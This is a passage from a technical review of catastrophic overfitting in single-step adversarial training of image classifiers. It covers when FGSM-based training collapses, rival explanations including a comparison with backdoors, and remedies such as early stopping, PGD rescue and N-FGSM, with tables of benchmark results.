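Using an earlier checkpoint undoes most of the damage from robust overfitting. In one CIFAR-10 example, where the attack was limited in the overall size of its change rather than the change per pixel, stopping early reduced the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Wang and colleagues' PGD training fits the same pattern. Their PGD-7 network scored 48.95% under PGD-50 after 60 epochs and 39.01% after 200, although the two runs also used different learning rate schedules.

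Preventing the collapse does not prevent the loss of robustness in longer training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks for up to 200 epochs with FGSM and GradAlign, a penalty that prevents the collapse. None collapsed, but the longer runs still ended slightly less robust. The two problems may share a mechanism, though, since *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links both to the loss of features that several classes have in common.

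### When the collapse occurs

Four conditions make catastrophic overfitting more likely: a large budget, a large attack step, long training, and certain datasets.

The budget has the clearest effect. In 30-epoch CIFAR-10 runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255. The random start in FGSM-RS extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 FGSM-RS also ended with no robustness. The following results are averages over five seeds, measured under PGD-50 with ten restarts, for models trained without early stopping. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

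| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% | 43.16% | 18.50% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

All five free-training networks gave every image the same label. Their 18.50% is the share of test images that belong to that class, so it does not reflect robustness.

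A larger budget does not allow a larger step. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained FGSM-RS for 200 epochs, reducing the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. At a budget of 8/255, training collapsed whenever the step exceeded the budget, so the recommended step of 1.25ε was too large. At 16/255, it collapsed whenever the step exceeded half the budget, so the limit was about 8/255 in both cases.

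A small enough step can make the random start unnecessary. In a test by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, plain FGSM training with early stopping and a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 reached 45.35%, while FGSM-RS reached 45.60%. In the 200-epoch runs, plain FGSM needed a step of 5/255 or less to avoid the collapse. But without a random start, an attack with a small step never reaches the outer part of the budget, so the network trains against a weaker attack than the one it faces in testing.

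Training length explains many of the contradictory reports about FGSM-RS. The original runs lasted 15 or 30 epochs. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained FGSM-RS with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. Runs that survived past the first learning-rate drop at epoch 50 became more robust than the 30-epoch networks before they collapsed. Stopping at 30 epochs avoids most collapses but gives up this gain.

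The outcome also depends on the random seed. In benchmark results that Pan reports for 100-epoch training on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS averaged 43.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 44.33% of ordinary PGD training. The standard deviation between seeds was 5.33 points for FGSM-RS and 0.08 for PGD, even though the benchmark kept the best checkpoint from each run. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a single-step method is reliable.

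The table shows that SVHN is more prone to collapse than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 may be too. Wang and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the attack's size for each image. It scored 38.39% under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10 but 0.03% on CIFAR-100. They suspect that CIFAR-100 is harder because it has more classes and a tenth as many training images per class. They recommend testing any proposed remedy on CIFAR-100.

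On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, while FGSM-RS collapsed at 6/255 after about three epochs. At 6/255, plain FGSM finished with a score of 20.6% and FGSM-RS with 0.1%, the reverse of their order on CIFAR-10. They lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds, so the collapse may have been an unlucky run.

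The role of network size is less clear. Huang and colleagues' WideResNet collapsed under FGSM-RS when their ResNet-18 did not, but Li and colleagues trained a WideResNet for 30 epochs and reached 46.36% accuracy under PGD-50. Collapse does not require a large network, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in one with a single convolutional layer of four filters.

### Other attacks that fail in training

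The problem also occurred when Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one step of DeepFool instead of the sign step. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, estimates how far the image is from the nearest decision boundary and moves the image slightly past it. With their overshoot of 2%, an image estimated to be 3 brightness levels from the boundary moves by 3.06 levels. The size of the change therefore varies from image to image, while FGSM always uses the full step.

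One-step DeepFool training also collapsed at a budget of 8/255, but more slowly. Accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. Training stayed stable at 6/255, and with a random start up to 16/255, although the networks trained with a random start were less robust than they could have been.

Training with multi-step attacks can collapse too, though *SORA* describes the collapse as more common in single-step training. At a budget of 8/255, Wang and colleagues saw plain FGSM training collapse at epoch 19, while PGD-2 training, which needs three passes per update instead of two, remained stable. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, however, PGD-2 training averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some of the five runs had collapsed. PGD-10 training did not collapse in any of these tests.

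### Detecting the collapse and stopping early

Later methods such as N-FGSM and GradAlign try to prevent the collapse. A simpler approach is to let it happen, detect it and limit the damage.

To detect the collapse, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of every epoch. If accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped, they stopped training and used the previous checkpoint as the final network. Training images are sufficient because the collapse affects them as much as test images. An epoch of FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 takes 782 passes, so the check's few extra passes add less than 1%. A common alternative is to run PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch, which adds about a tenth to the computation of single-step training but also helps select the best checkpoint.

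Early stopping preserves some robustness but leaves the network undertrained. The two runs in the table of starting points that stopped early had about 71% clean accuracy, 13 points below the best FGSM-RS run, and were 6 to 7 points less robust. The run with a zero start ended after about two-thirds of the usual time, when the learning rate was still more than half its peak, so it missed the final phase of small updates that refine the network. The loss of robustness grows with the perturbation budget. At 16/255, FGSM-RS with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy in the tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, while PGD-10 training reached 30.65%.

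The check can miss a collapse if its attack is too weak. In a collapsing run that Pan examined, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the network. Three such steps can move a pixel at most 6/255 from its starting value. PGD-10 is more reliable but can also fail. One collapsed network, trained by a single-step method with a modified loss, scored 43.2% under PGD-10 on held-out images and 7.5% under AutoAttack. Another kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images although its test-set accuracy under PGD-50 had fallen to 25.6%.

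Monitoring once per epoch can detect a collapse but not predict one. Pan tried several statistics from training logs, and the variance-based ones gave a warning in only 3 of 11 failed runs. A widening gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy wasn't a useful warning either, because gaps of 15 points also occurred in healthy runs.

### Switching briefly to PGD

A collapsed network can regain its robustness quickly if the attack becomes effective again. Li and colleagues compared two 30-epoch FGSM-RS runs, one that appeared to succeed and one that appeared to collapse around epoch 26. When they tested both every ten batches during the last five epochs, they found that the seemingly successful run had also collapsed but had recovered within a few batches, which tests at the end of each epoch had missed. They concluded that the random start often helps a network recover from a collapse, and does not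 simply prevent one.

Their remedy makes the recovery deliberate:

1. Train with FGSM-RS.
2. Every 20 batches, measure accuracy under PGD on a random batch of held-out images.
3. If it has fallen by more than 10 percentage points since the last check, train on PGD-10 examples for the next 20 batches.
4. Otherwise, continue with FGSM-RS.

Twenty batches take 40 passes with FGSM-RS and 220 with PGD-10, so each rescue adds 180 passes, almost a quarter of an FGSM-RS epoch on CIFAR-10. False alarms add just as many, and they are likely because accuracy on a single batch is noisy. With 128 images and a true accuracy of 45%, chance alone would produce a ten-point drop in about one check in twenty, or roughly once per epoch. The rule also compares each check only with the previous one, so a rescue that failed to restore robustness would not trigger another.

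The rescue makes long training possible. Li and colleagues reported these averages over five ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, under PGD-50 with ten restarts:

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS, 30 epochs | 83.41% | 46.14% | 12.4 |
| FGSM-RS with PGD rescue | 83.54% | 48.43% | 28.3 |
| FGSM-RS with PGD rescue, then PGD | 83.18% | 53.09% | 40.7 |
| PGD with early stopping | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166.5 |

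The rescue added 2.3 points of robustness but more than doubled the training time, mainly because the runs were longer. To check that the recovered robustness was not specific to PGD, the researchers also ran other attacks on a network immediately after a rescue. It scored 39.41% under PGD-50 and 38.68% under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

The method in the third row warms up with 70 epochs of single-step training at half the budget, 4/255, then switches to PGD at 8/255 for fewer than ten epochs. This was more robust than full PGD training and took a quarter of the time. The smaller initial budget explains only part of the advantage, because PGD training with the same change of budget reached 52.14%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the warm-up method reached 21.82% in 592 minutes, and full PGD training reached 21.62% in 2,100 minutes. Li and colleagues did not report AutoAttack scores for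 the final networks, so the small advantage over PGD is less certain than the saving in time.

PGD training can also be scheduled in advance, which requires no monitoring. MOAT, proposed by Wang and colleagues, repeats a cycle of one epoch on clean images, one with FGSM-RS and one with PGD. With PGD-2 in the third epoch, the three epochs take one, two and three passes per update, averaging two, the same as FGSM-RS. In 60-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, this version reached 41.36% accuracy under AutoAttack in 123 minutes, while FGSM-RS took the same time and its accuracy fell to zero. A version that increases the number of PGD steps from two to five to eight over the run reached 45.68% in 183 minutes, close to the 46.88% that PGD-7 training reached in 464 minutes.

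## Explanations of catastrophic overfitting

Early stopping and brief returns to PGD limit the damage from catastrophic overfitting, but neither depends on knowing its cause. Researchers broadly agree that the immediate cause of the collapse is that the single-step attack stops finding adversarial examples, so training no longer rewards robustness. They disagree about why the attack fails so suddenly. The main explanations concern the shape of the loss around each image, the fixed size of the attack step, the signs of very small gradients, hidden patterns in the attack, and the path the weights take during training.

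### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst permitted change if the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how much the gradient varies there. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly changed copy:

alignment = E[ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random change of up to ε per pixel, and E is the average over images and random changes. An alignment of 1 means the gradient points in the same direction throughout the budget, and 0 means the two gradients are perpendicular.

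In the run whose PGD accuracy fell to zero around epoch 23, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped similarly. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also found that local linearity changed drastically when the collapse occurred, while TRADES, a multi-step training method, kept the departure from linearity negligible throughout. On ImageNet, alignment declined gradually in FGSM training at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and no collapse occurred. In the FGSM-RS run that collapsed at 6/255, alignment and robustness fell together.

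This account also explains why FGSM training works at first. An untrained ResNet-18 already has an alignment of 0.85. For a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 when the network has very many filters and image patches.

In their smallest example of a collapse, a one-layer network with four filters, they traced the collapse to a single filter that had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. The filter's output was negative on most patches of an unaltered image, so most of its units were inactive, but slight random noise activated nearly half of them. If all patches have equal output weights, the alignment for one filter is the number of patches active both before and after the noise, divided by the square root of the product of the number active before and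 the number active after. Suppose 2 of 100 patches are active before the noise and 50 after it, with one patch in common. The alignment is 1/√(2 × 50) = 0.1. When the researchers set the real filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. They found no comparable filter in deep networks.

The GradAlign penalty, which keeps alignment high, prevented the collapse in their experiments, so the loss of linearity is probably more than a side effect, but it may not always lead to a collapse. Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a five-layer network with FGSM at a budget of 16/255. The network's robustness kept rising after alignment had fallen considerably, then declined, and eventually recovered even though alignment was almost zero. They tested only 1,000 images and used only PGD-10, which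 can overstate robustness when gradients vary this much.

### Whether a random start works by shrinking the attack

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start in FGSM-RS helps by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε, so its examples all lie at corners of the permitted set, while FGSM-RS also produces examples inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by moving every PGD training example to a corner. The resulting networks reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so a network does not need examples from the interior.

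They proposed instead that the random start makes the attack smaller on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For an image with d values and a step size of α, they proved that the average length of the FGSM-RS perturbation is at most

√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With a budget of 8/255 and the recommended step of 10/255, the formula gives √d · 7.1/255, compared with √d · 8/255 for plain FGSM. This fits the earlier finding that plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 is about as robust as FGSM-RS. It also fits the collapse of FGSM-RS at a step of 16/255, where the formula gives √d · 8/255 and the random start no longer shortens the perturbation.

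Results from a later method, N-FGSM, contradict the argument about perturbation size. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, which adds noise of up to 2ε per pixel and then takes a full FGSM step without clipping the result. If the noise does not affect the sign of the gradient, the root-mean-square change per pixel is √(4/3 + 1) · ε, or about 12/255 for a budget of 8/255. These perturbations are much larger than those of FGSM-RS, yet N-FGSM avoided collapse at budgets where FGSM-RS failed. The loss surface stayed smooth, which is consistent with the importance of local linearity. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise itself smooths the loss. If so, using small perturbations is only one way to keep the linear approximation accurate.

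### Distorted decision boundaries

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) shows that a collapsed network classifies many images correctly after the full FGSM step but misclassifies them after a shorter step in the same direction. Kim et al. call this decision boundary distortion.

A one-dimensional example shows how it defeats FGSM. Suppose an attack can change a single pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. Let the margin be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so a negative margin means that the network misclassifies the image. For a change of δ, let the margin be

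m(δ) = 1 − δ + δ²/8

| Change δ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

At the original image, the margin falls by 1 per level, so a linear approximation predicts a margin of −7 at δ = 8. FGSM moves the pixel there, but the true margin is 1, the same as for the unaltered image. PGD with a step size of 2 moves to δ = 2 and then to δ = 4, where the slope is zero and the attack stops. The network misclassifies the image at every point between about 1.2 and 6.8, but classifies it correctly at δ = 0 and δ = 8. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.31 for the FGSM example and 1.31 for the PGD example. FGSM training therefore does little to correct the error.

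A random start sometimes exposes the error. With a step of 10, a start at −6 leads to δ = 4, while a start at 0 leads to δ = 8 after clipping. About 30% of starts end where the network misclassifies the image. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that random starts often help a network recover from a collapse.

To measure distortion, Kim and colleagues took the images that a network classified correctly both unaltered and after the full FGSM step. They counted how many of these the network misclassified at one or more of 100 points between the two. In a 200-epoch FGSM-RS run on CIFAR-10, distortion appeared at epoch 22, when PGD-7 accuracy collapsed. Distortion was absent from epoch 45 to epoch 72, and robustness returned. After that, distortion came back and robustness was lost again for the rest of training. Networks trained with PGD-2 or TRADES never showed distortion.

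During the later collapse, the squared length of the image gradient grew about 35-fold. PGD's perturbations became smaller, as expected if adversarial examples lie closer to the image. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) also observed gradient length increasing very rapidly during a collapse.

Kim and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting to the attack's fixed size, not its direction, and their remedy is to vary the size for each image. Their preprint (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2020) concluded that distortion leads to catastrophic overfitting, while the published version calls it a possible reason.

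Other experiments weaken the claim that the fixed perturbation size causes collapse. The corner version of PGD didn't collapse, although it also trained only on full-size perturbations. One-step DeepFool collapsed even though its perturbation size varies from image to image. Collapse also affects the direction of the perturbations, since those from FGSM and PGD become almost perpendicular. Distortion therefore describes a collapsed network well, but training only at full size does not seem enough to produce it.

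### Unstable signs of tiny gradients

FGSM moves a pixel by the full step even when its gradient is almost zero. If a weight update changes one pixel's gradient from 0.001 to −0.001, its perturbation goes from +8 to −8. A pixel whose gradient changes from 0.5 to 0.4 keeps the same perturbation, although its gradient changed 50 times as much.

Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, argue that such reversals cause the collapse. Robust networks tend to have many image gradients close to zero, which could explain why the failure comes late in training. To support this argument, they differentiate the FGSM training loss with respect to the weights, including the weights' effect on the attack. The sign function jumps at zero, so its derivative there is infinite. Suppose a pixel's gradient depends on the weights and is zero at the original image but not at the attacked image. At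 a minimum of the training loss, the ordinary weight gradient, which leaves out the effect on the attack, would then have to be huge to balance the infinite term. They infer that the weights may undergo a huge update as training approaches a minimum.

The derivation does not match FGSM training in practice. Ordinary implementations treat the attacked image as fixed data and do not differentiate through the attack, so their weight updates need not satisfy this equation.

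The measurements are more persuasive than the derivation. In a run that collapsed, the weights of three convolution kernels changed far more during the collapse epoch than before it, and FGSM's perturbations of the same batch also changed abruptly. Ignoring the smallest 35% of gradient values in the training attack kept the perturbations from changing abruptly, but it also prevented the collapse, so the comparison cannot show whether unstable gradient signs cause the collapse or result from it.

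Weakening the attack does not fully explain the benefit. FGSM-RS with a step size of 8/255 used smaller perturbations on average than either of the paper's two remedies, but reached only 45.44% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 47.85% for the better remedy.

Golgooni and colleagues acknowledge that many small gradients may be harmless. They could not fully explain why they had to ignore the smallest 70% on SVHN to prevent the collapse, and they left open why a large weight update would destroy robustness. Huang and colleagues found that images with large overall gradients are the most likely to trigger a collapse. When they trained FGSM-RS on groups of CIFAR-10 images sorted by gradient length, training on the groups with the longest gradients collapsed first as the step size increased. Both findings can hold because an image with a long gradient can still have many pixels with gradients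 near zero.

### Easy features as a shortcut

A network could lose its local linearity because of the features it learns from the data. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested this by adding a faint class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 image:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

The added pattern v(y) depends only on the label y and is +1 or −1 at every pixel, scaled by β. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training did not collapse on the original images or when the patterns were much weaker than the budget. When the patterns were much stronger, the network could classify robustly from them alone. When they were about as strong as the budget, robust accuracy fell to zero. The researchers also induced collapses on CIFAR-100, SVHN and larger images.

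They then examined networks trained with patterns of strength 8/255 and a budget of 6/255. They tested each network on images with no pattern or with another class's pattern to see which information it used. The network trained normally relied only on the patterns, while the PGD-trained network combined them with the original image content. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then relied on the patterns alone.

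Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a clue to what happened in the curvature of the loss, which they measured as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The curvature rose steeply under both PGD and FGSM training shortly before epoch 8. It then levelled off under PGD but surged under FGSM, ending 100 times as high. They saw the same two phases on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

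In a further test, they removed from the images everything that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network had no reason to combine the two. Curvature stayed low, and none of the settings they tried caused a collapse. They concluded that combining easy and difficult features makes the network more curved, and that the curvature makes FGSM ineffective. Training then no longer rewards robustness, so the network goes back to relying on the easiest features.

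This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers produced and prevented the collapse by changing only the data. However, the added patterns are much simpler than natural features, and it is unclear which features of ordinary images would have the same effect. Fine detail is one candidate, since removing it from CIFAR-10 raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0% at a budget of 8/255, though accuracy remained at zero at 16/255. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* linked the collapse to a loss of features shared between classes, which is compatible with this account.

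### The comparison with backdoors

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, or trigger, to some training images so that a network learns to assign any image containing it to a chosen class. A related technique, unlearnable data, protects images from unwanted use by adding perturbations to all the training images while keeping the correct labels, so that the network learns the perturbations and performs poorly on clean images.

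*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a collapsed network has learned something like a backdoor. On this account, FGSM perturbations generated from the network contain weak triggers for the correct class, which the network processes along a separate internal path. This would explain how a collapsed network can classify FGSM examples more accurately than clean images.

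Zhao and colleagues first compared the FGSM perturbations of different classes in a ResNet-18 trained at 16/255. The classes were clearly separate before catastrophic overfitting but overlapped almost completely afterwards. They take this as evidence that a second path dominates the gradient. The overlap also poses a problem for their theory, because a trigger for a class should distinguish it from the others. They reply that the triggers are only a small part of the perturbations.

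Their next test penalised perturbations that resembled the running average for their class, to stop the network from using such triggers. They also tried a common backdoor remedy, which is to train the affected network on clean images for one epoch before resuming adversarial training. Finally, they noticed that collapsed networks had some weights far from the average for their layer, and added a penalty on these outliers. The results for FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, from the end of training, were as follows:

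| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With penalty on class patterns | 73.34% | 21.00% | 14.76% |
| With one epoch on clean images after collapse | 73.79% | 21.75% | 15.11% |
| With penalty on outlying weights | 74.84% | 22.70% | 15.70% |

All three changes restored some robustness, but this does not prove that triggers caused the failure. A penalty on class patterns may work by keeping the attack varied enough to remain effective. Training on clean images could smooth the loss around them without removing any trigger. Zhao and colleagues also report that the collapse tends to return after this training. Outlying weights could equally make the loss more curved.

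A more specific test applied the weight penalty to ordinary training on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images. With perturbations of at most 6/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 10.05% to 86.48%, nearly matching adversarial training. Catastrophic overfitting and unlearnable data may therefore involve similar changes to the weights. At 8/255, however, the penalty raised accuracy from 9.85% to only 46.57%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overfitting resembles unlearnable data with a weak trigger.

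Another measurement fits the theory less well. Within a class, FGSM perturbations were less alike than PGD perturbations, whereas one would expect a shared trigger to make them more alike. The network's predictions on the FGSM examples were more uniform, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of directions that one step can explore. A decisive test, which they leave to future work, would be to extract a trigger from a collapsed network and use it to make a healthy one collapse.

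### Weight drift

Pan asked how the weights move during a collapse. In a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Pan saved the current weights and the weight average every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds. Two consecutive checkpoints show how little warning clean accuracy gives:

| Measurement | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
| --- | --- | --- |
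| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The weight average kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44–46% throughout. It is stable partly because it lags behind the current weights. Each batch moves it only 0.05% of the way towards them, so after 100 batches the new weights contribute about 5%. The lag is probably not the whole reason, because in 7 of 11 CIFAR-10 runs from a public benchmark where the current weights collapsed, the average did not collapse within 100 epochs. In the other four, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights.

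Pan next examined the networks that lie between the average w̄ and the current weights w:

w(s) = w̄ + s · (w − w̄), for s from 0 to 1

Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints around the collapse and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path. For the pairs saved after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value, and the sharpest decline started at s = 0.6 to 0.8. A network can therefore move from robust to fragile weights without crossing a region of high training loss.

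The percentage may make the loss look flatter than it is. The training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which normally gives the correct class a target probability of 0.64 and each of the other nine classes 0.04. The lowest possible cross-entropy is then 1.44, and assigning every class equal probability gives 2.30. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, a 7.5% change from 1.9 is 0.14, about a sixth of the difference between those two values. This is small compared with the drop in robustness, but not negligible.

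More frequent checkpoints showed that the training attack deteriorates before the network loses robustness. The cosine similarity between the perturbations from the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy dropped only afterward. Images also became vulnerable at different times. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These images had smaller margins when clean, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the rest. The order in which images failed was partly the same in a separately trained network.

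From these measurements Pan draws three propositions, stated informally and without full proofs:

- If moving the weights in some direction barely changes the training loss, training exerts almost no force in that direction, and random variation between batches makes the weights drift.
- If the drift has no consistent direction, the weight average cancels most of it.
- Resetting the weights to their average therefore restores robustness with little effect on the training loss.

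The plain FGSM run that Pan measured does not meet the condition in the second proposition. Pan reports that the run's drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average with it, and that resets did not fix this kind of training. The collapse also happened at similar times across the three seeds, which suggests something more regular than random drift. Pan argues that the condition holds for the training method that uses the reset, which has extra loss terms.

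The second proposition is also mathematically inconsistent. It assumes that the displacement is stationary, so its variance should stay constant, but it also has that variance growing with the number of updates. If the weights followed a random walk, the variance of their running average would grow too, at about a third of the rate, so averaging would reduce the drift but not eliminate it.

### Which explanations are compatible

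Loss of linearity and boundary distortion describe the same geometry. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient changes direction at δ = 4. A random point between −8 and 8 lies above 4 a quarter of the time, so gradient alignment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 instead of 1. In Pan's finer measurements, the attack loses its direction before the network loses its robustness, as the linearity account requires.

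The shortcut experiments give a reason for the loss of linearity that fits Pan's measurements better than random drift does. If easy features improve clean accuracy and FGSM no longer penalises their use, training pushes the weights in a consistent direction. This would also explain why clean accuracy rises during the collapse. In the backdoor account, the network also takes a shortcut, but it lies in the attack's perturbations, whereas Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues place it in the images. A network could use both kinds of shortcut.

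Unstable gradient signs make the attack change abruptly after small weight updates, which could speed up a collapse that has already begun. The evidence that they also start the collapse is weaker.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on where the damage lies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced it to one filter in a tiny network, and Zhao and colleagues suspect a limited set of outlying weights. In Pan's ResNet-18, eight groups of weights in the later layers accounted for 58% of the squared change. But when Pan restored the groups with the largest changes, up to 20% of the total, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy checkpoint. Most of the damage in a deep network therefore seems to be spread across many weights.

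## Preventing the failure by changing the attack

The most direct way to prevent catastrophic overfitting is to keep the single-step attack effective. Researchers have changed its starting point, its step size and which pixels it perturbs, usually without adding a gradient computation. Most of these methods, and the original results that follow, date from 2021 to 2024.

### N-FGSM: stronger noise without clipping

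N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, differs from FGSM-RS in using stronger noise and leaving out the clipping. For each image x with label y, it draws noise η uniformly between −k and k for every pixel and trains on

x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

The defaults are k = 2ε and α = ε. At a budget of 8/255, the noise changes a pixel by up to 16 brightness levels and the gradient step can change it by another 8, so a training image can differ from the original by three times the budget. The method needs two passes per update, like plain FGSM, and no extra storage.

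De Jorge and colleagues justify exceeding the budget by treating the noise as data augmentation, like cropping or flipping an image. The attack then takes a full step from the noisy image. Clipping to the original image's budget would cancel much of that step. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the attack adds 8 levels to a pixel. If the noise has already raised the pixel by 8 or more, the attack has no effect after clipping. Averaged over noise from −16 to 16, clipping reduces the step from 8 levels to 4.

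They tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Clipping reduced robustness, and the loss grew with the noise. Without clipping, the result depended on whether the noise was strong enough for the step size. These are the accuracies under PGD-50 that de Jorge and colleagues measured without clipping:

| Noise k | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 44.14% | 47.93% | 0.00% |
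| 8/255 | 44.44% | 48.16% | 49.68% |
| 16/255 | 44.44% | 48.12% | 49.77% |

Leaving out the clipping is not enough to prevent a collapse, because at a step of 12/255, even noise of 8/255 was too weak. Noise without a gradient step gave useful robustness only at small budgets. Stronger noise lowers clean accuracy only slightly. With a step of 8/255, increasing the noise from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by one point, whereas raising the step to 10/255 lowered it by another four.

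The advantage over FGSM-RS is greatest at large perturbation budgets. The next table gives PGD-50 accuracy for a ResNet-18 after 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds. It also gives the number of passes relative to plain FGSM training. GradAlign is the penalty on changing gradients.

| Training | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS | 1 | 66.12% | 46.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
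| N-FGSM | 1 | 67.09% | 48.12% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 67.13% | 48.14% | 34.51% | 26.64% |
| PGD-2 | 1.5 | 67.62% | 49.58% | 38.13% | 9.60% |
| PGD-10 | 5.5 | 68.29% | 51.33% | 39.93% | 32.22% |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign's robustness with a third of the compute. The two were also close under AutoAttack at 8/255, with robust accuracies of 44.36% for N-FGSM and 44.11% for GradAlign. PGD-10 training remained more robust, and its lead grew from about one percentage point at 4/255 to almost five at 16/255. On SVHN at 12/255, the lead was more than 11 points.

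N-FGSM's default settings do not work everywhere. On SVHN at 12/255, the ResNet-18 needed noise of 3ε, and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 needed 4ε. In a longer run at 8/255, N-FGSM did not collapse, but robust overfitting lowered its accuracy from 48.48% at the best checkpoint to 36.56% at the end of training.

On ImageNet, N-FGSM improved only slightly on FGSM-RS. At 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues measured 17.12% for N-FGSM, 16.49% for FGSM-RS and 0.08% for plain FGSM. They trained N-FGSM with a learning rate schedule that they had found by accident while debugging and that did not help the other two methods. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs at the same budget, FGSM-RS collapsed and plain FGSM did not, so the result of a single ImageNet run probably depends a lot on chance.

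### Searching for the right step size

In 2021, Kim and colleagues proposed a remedy for boundary distortion, where a shorter step fools the network but the full step does not. Their method divides the FGSM-RS perturbation into c equal parts, checks the network's prediction at each point between the original image and the full perturbation, and trains on the misclassified point nearest the original image. If the network misclassifies none of these points, the method uses the full perturbation. If the network already misclassifies the random starting point, the method trains on the original image.

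In the earlier one-dimensional example, the margin after a change of δ was 1 − δ + δ²/8, and FGSM went straight to δ = 8, where the network is correct. A search with c = 4 has candidates at δ = 2, 4, 6 and 8. It stops at 2, where the margin is −0.5, so the network trains on an input it misclassifies.

However, the search does not look for the worst error. In this example, the loss is 0.97 at δ = 2 and 1.31 at δ = 4. If the margin were instead 3 − δ, with no distortion, the search would stop at 4 and the network would never train on the much stronger attack at 8. This may explain why the method produces accurate networks with modest robustness.

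Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at 8/255:

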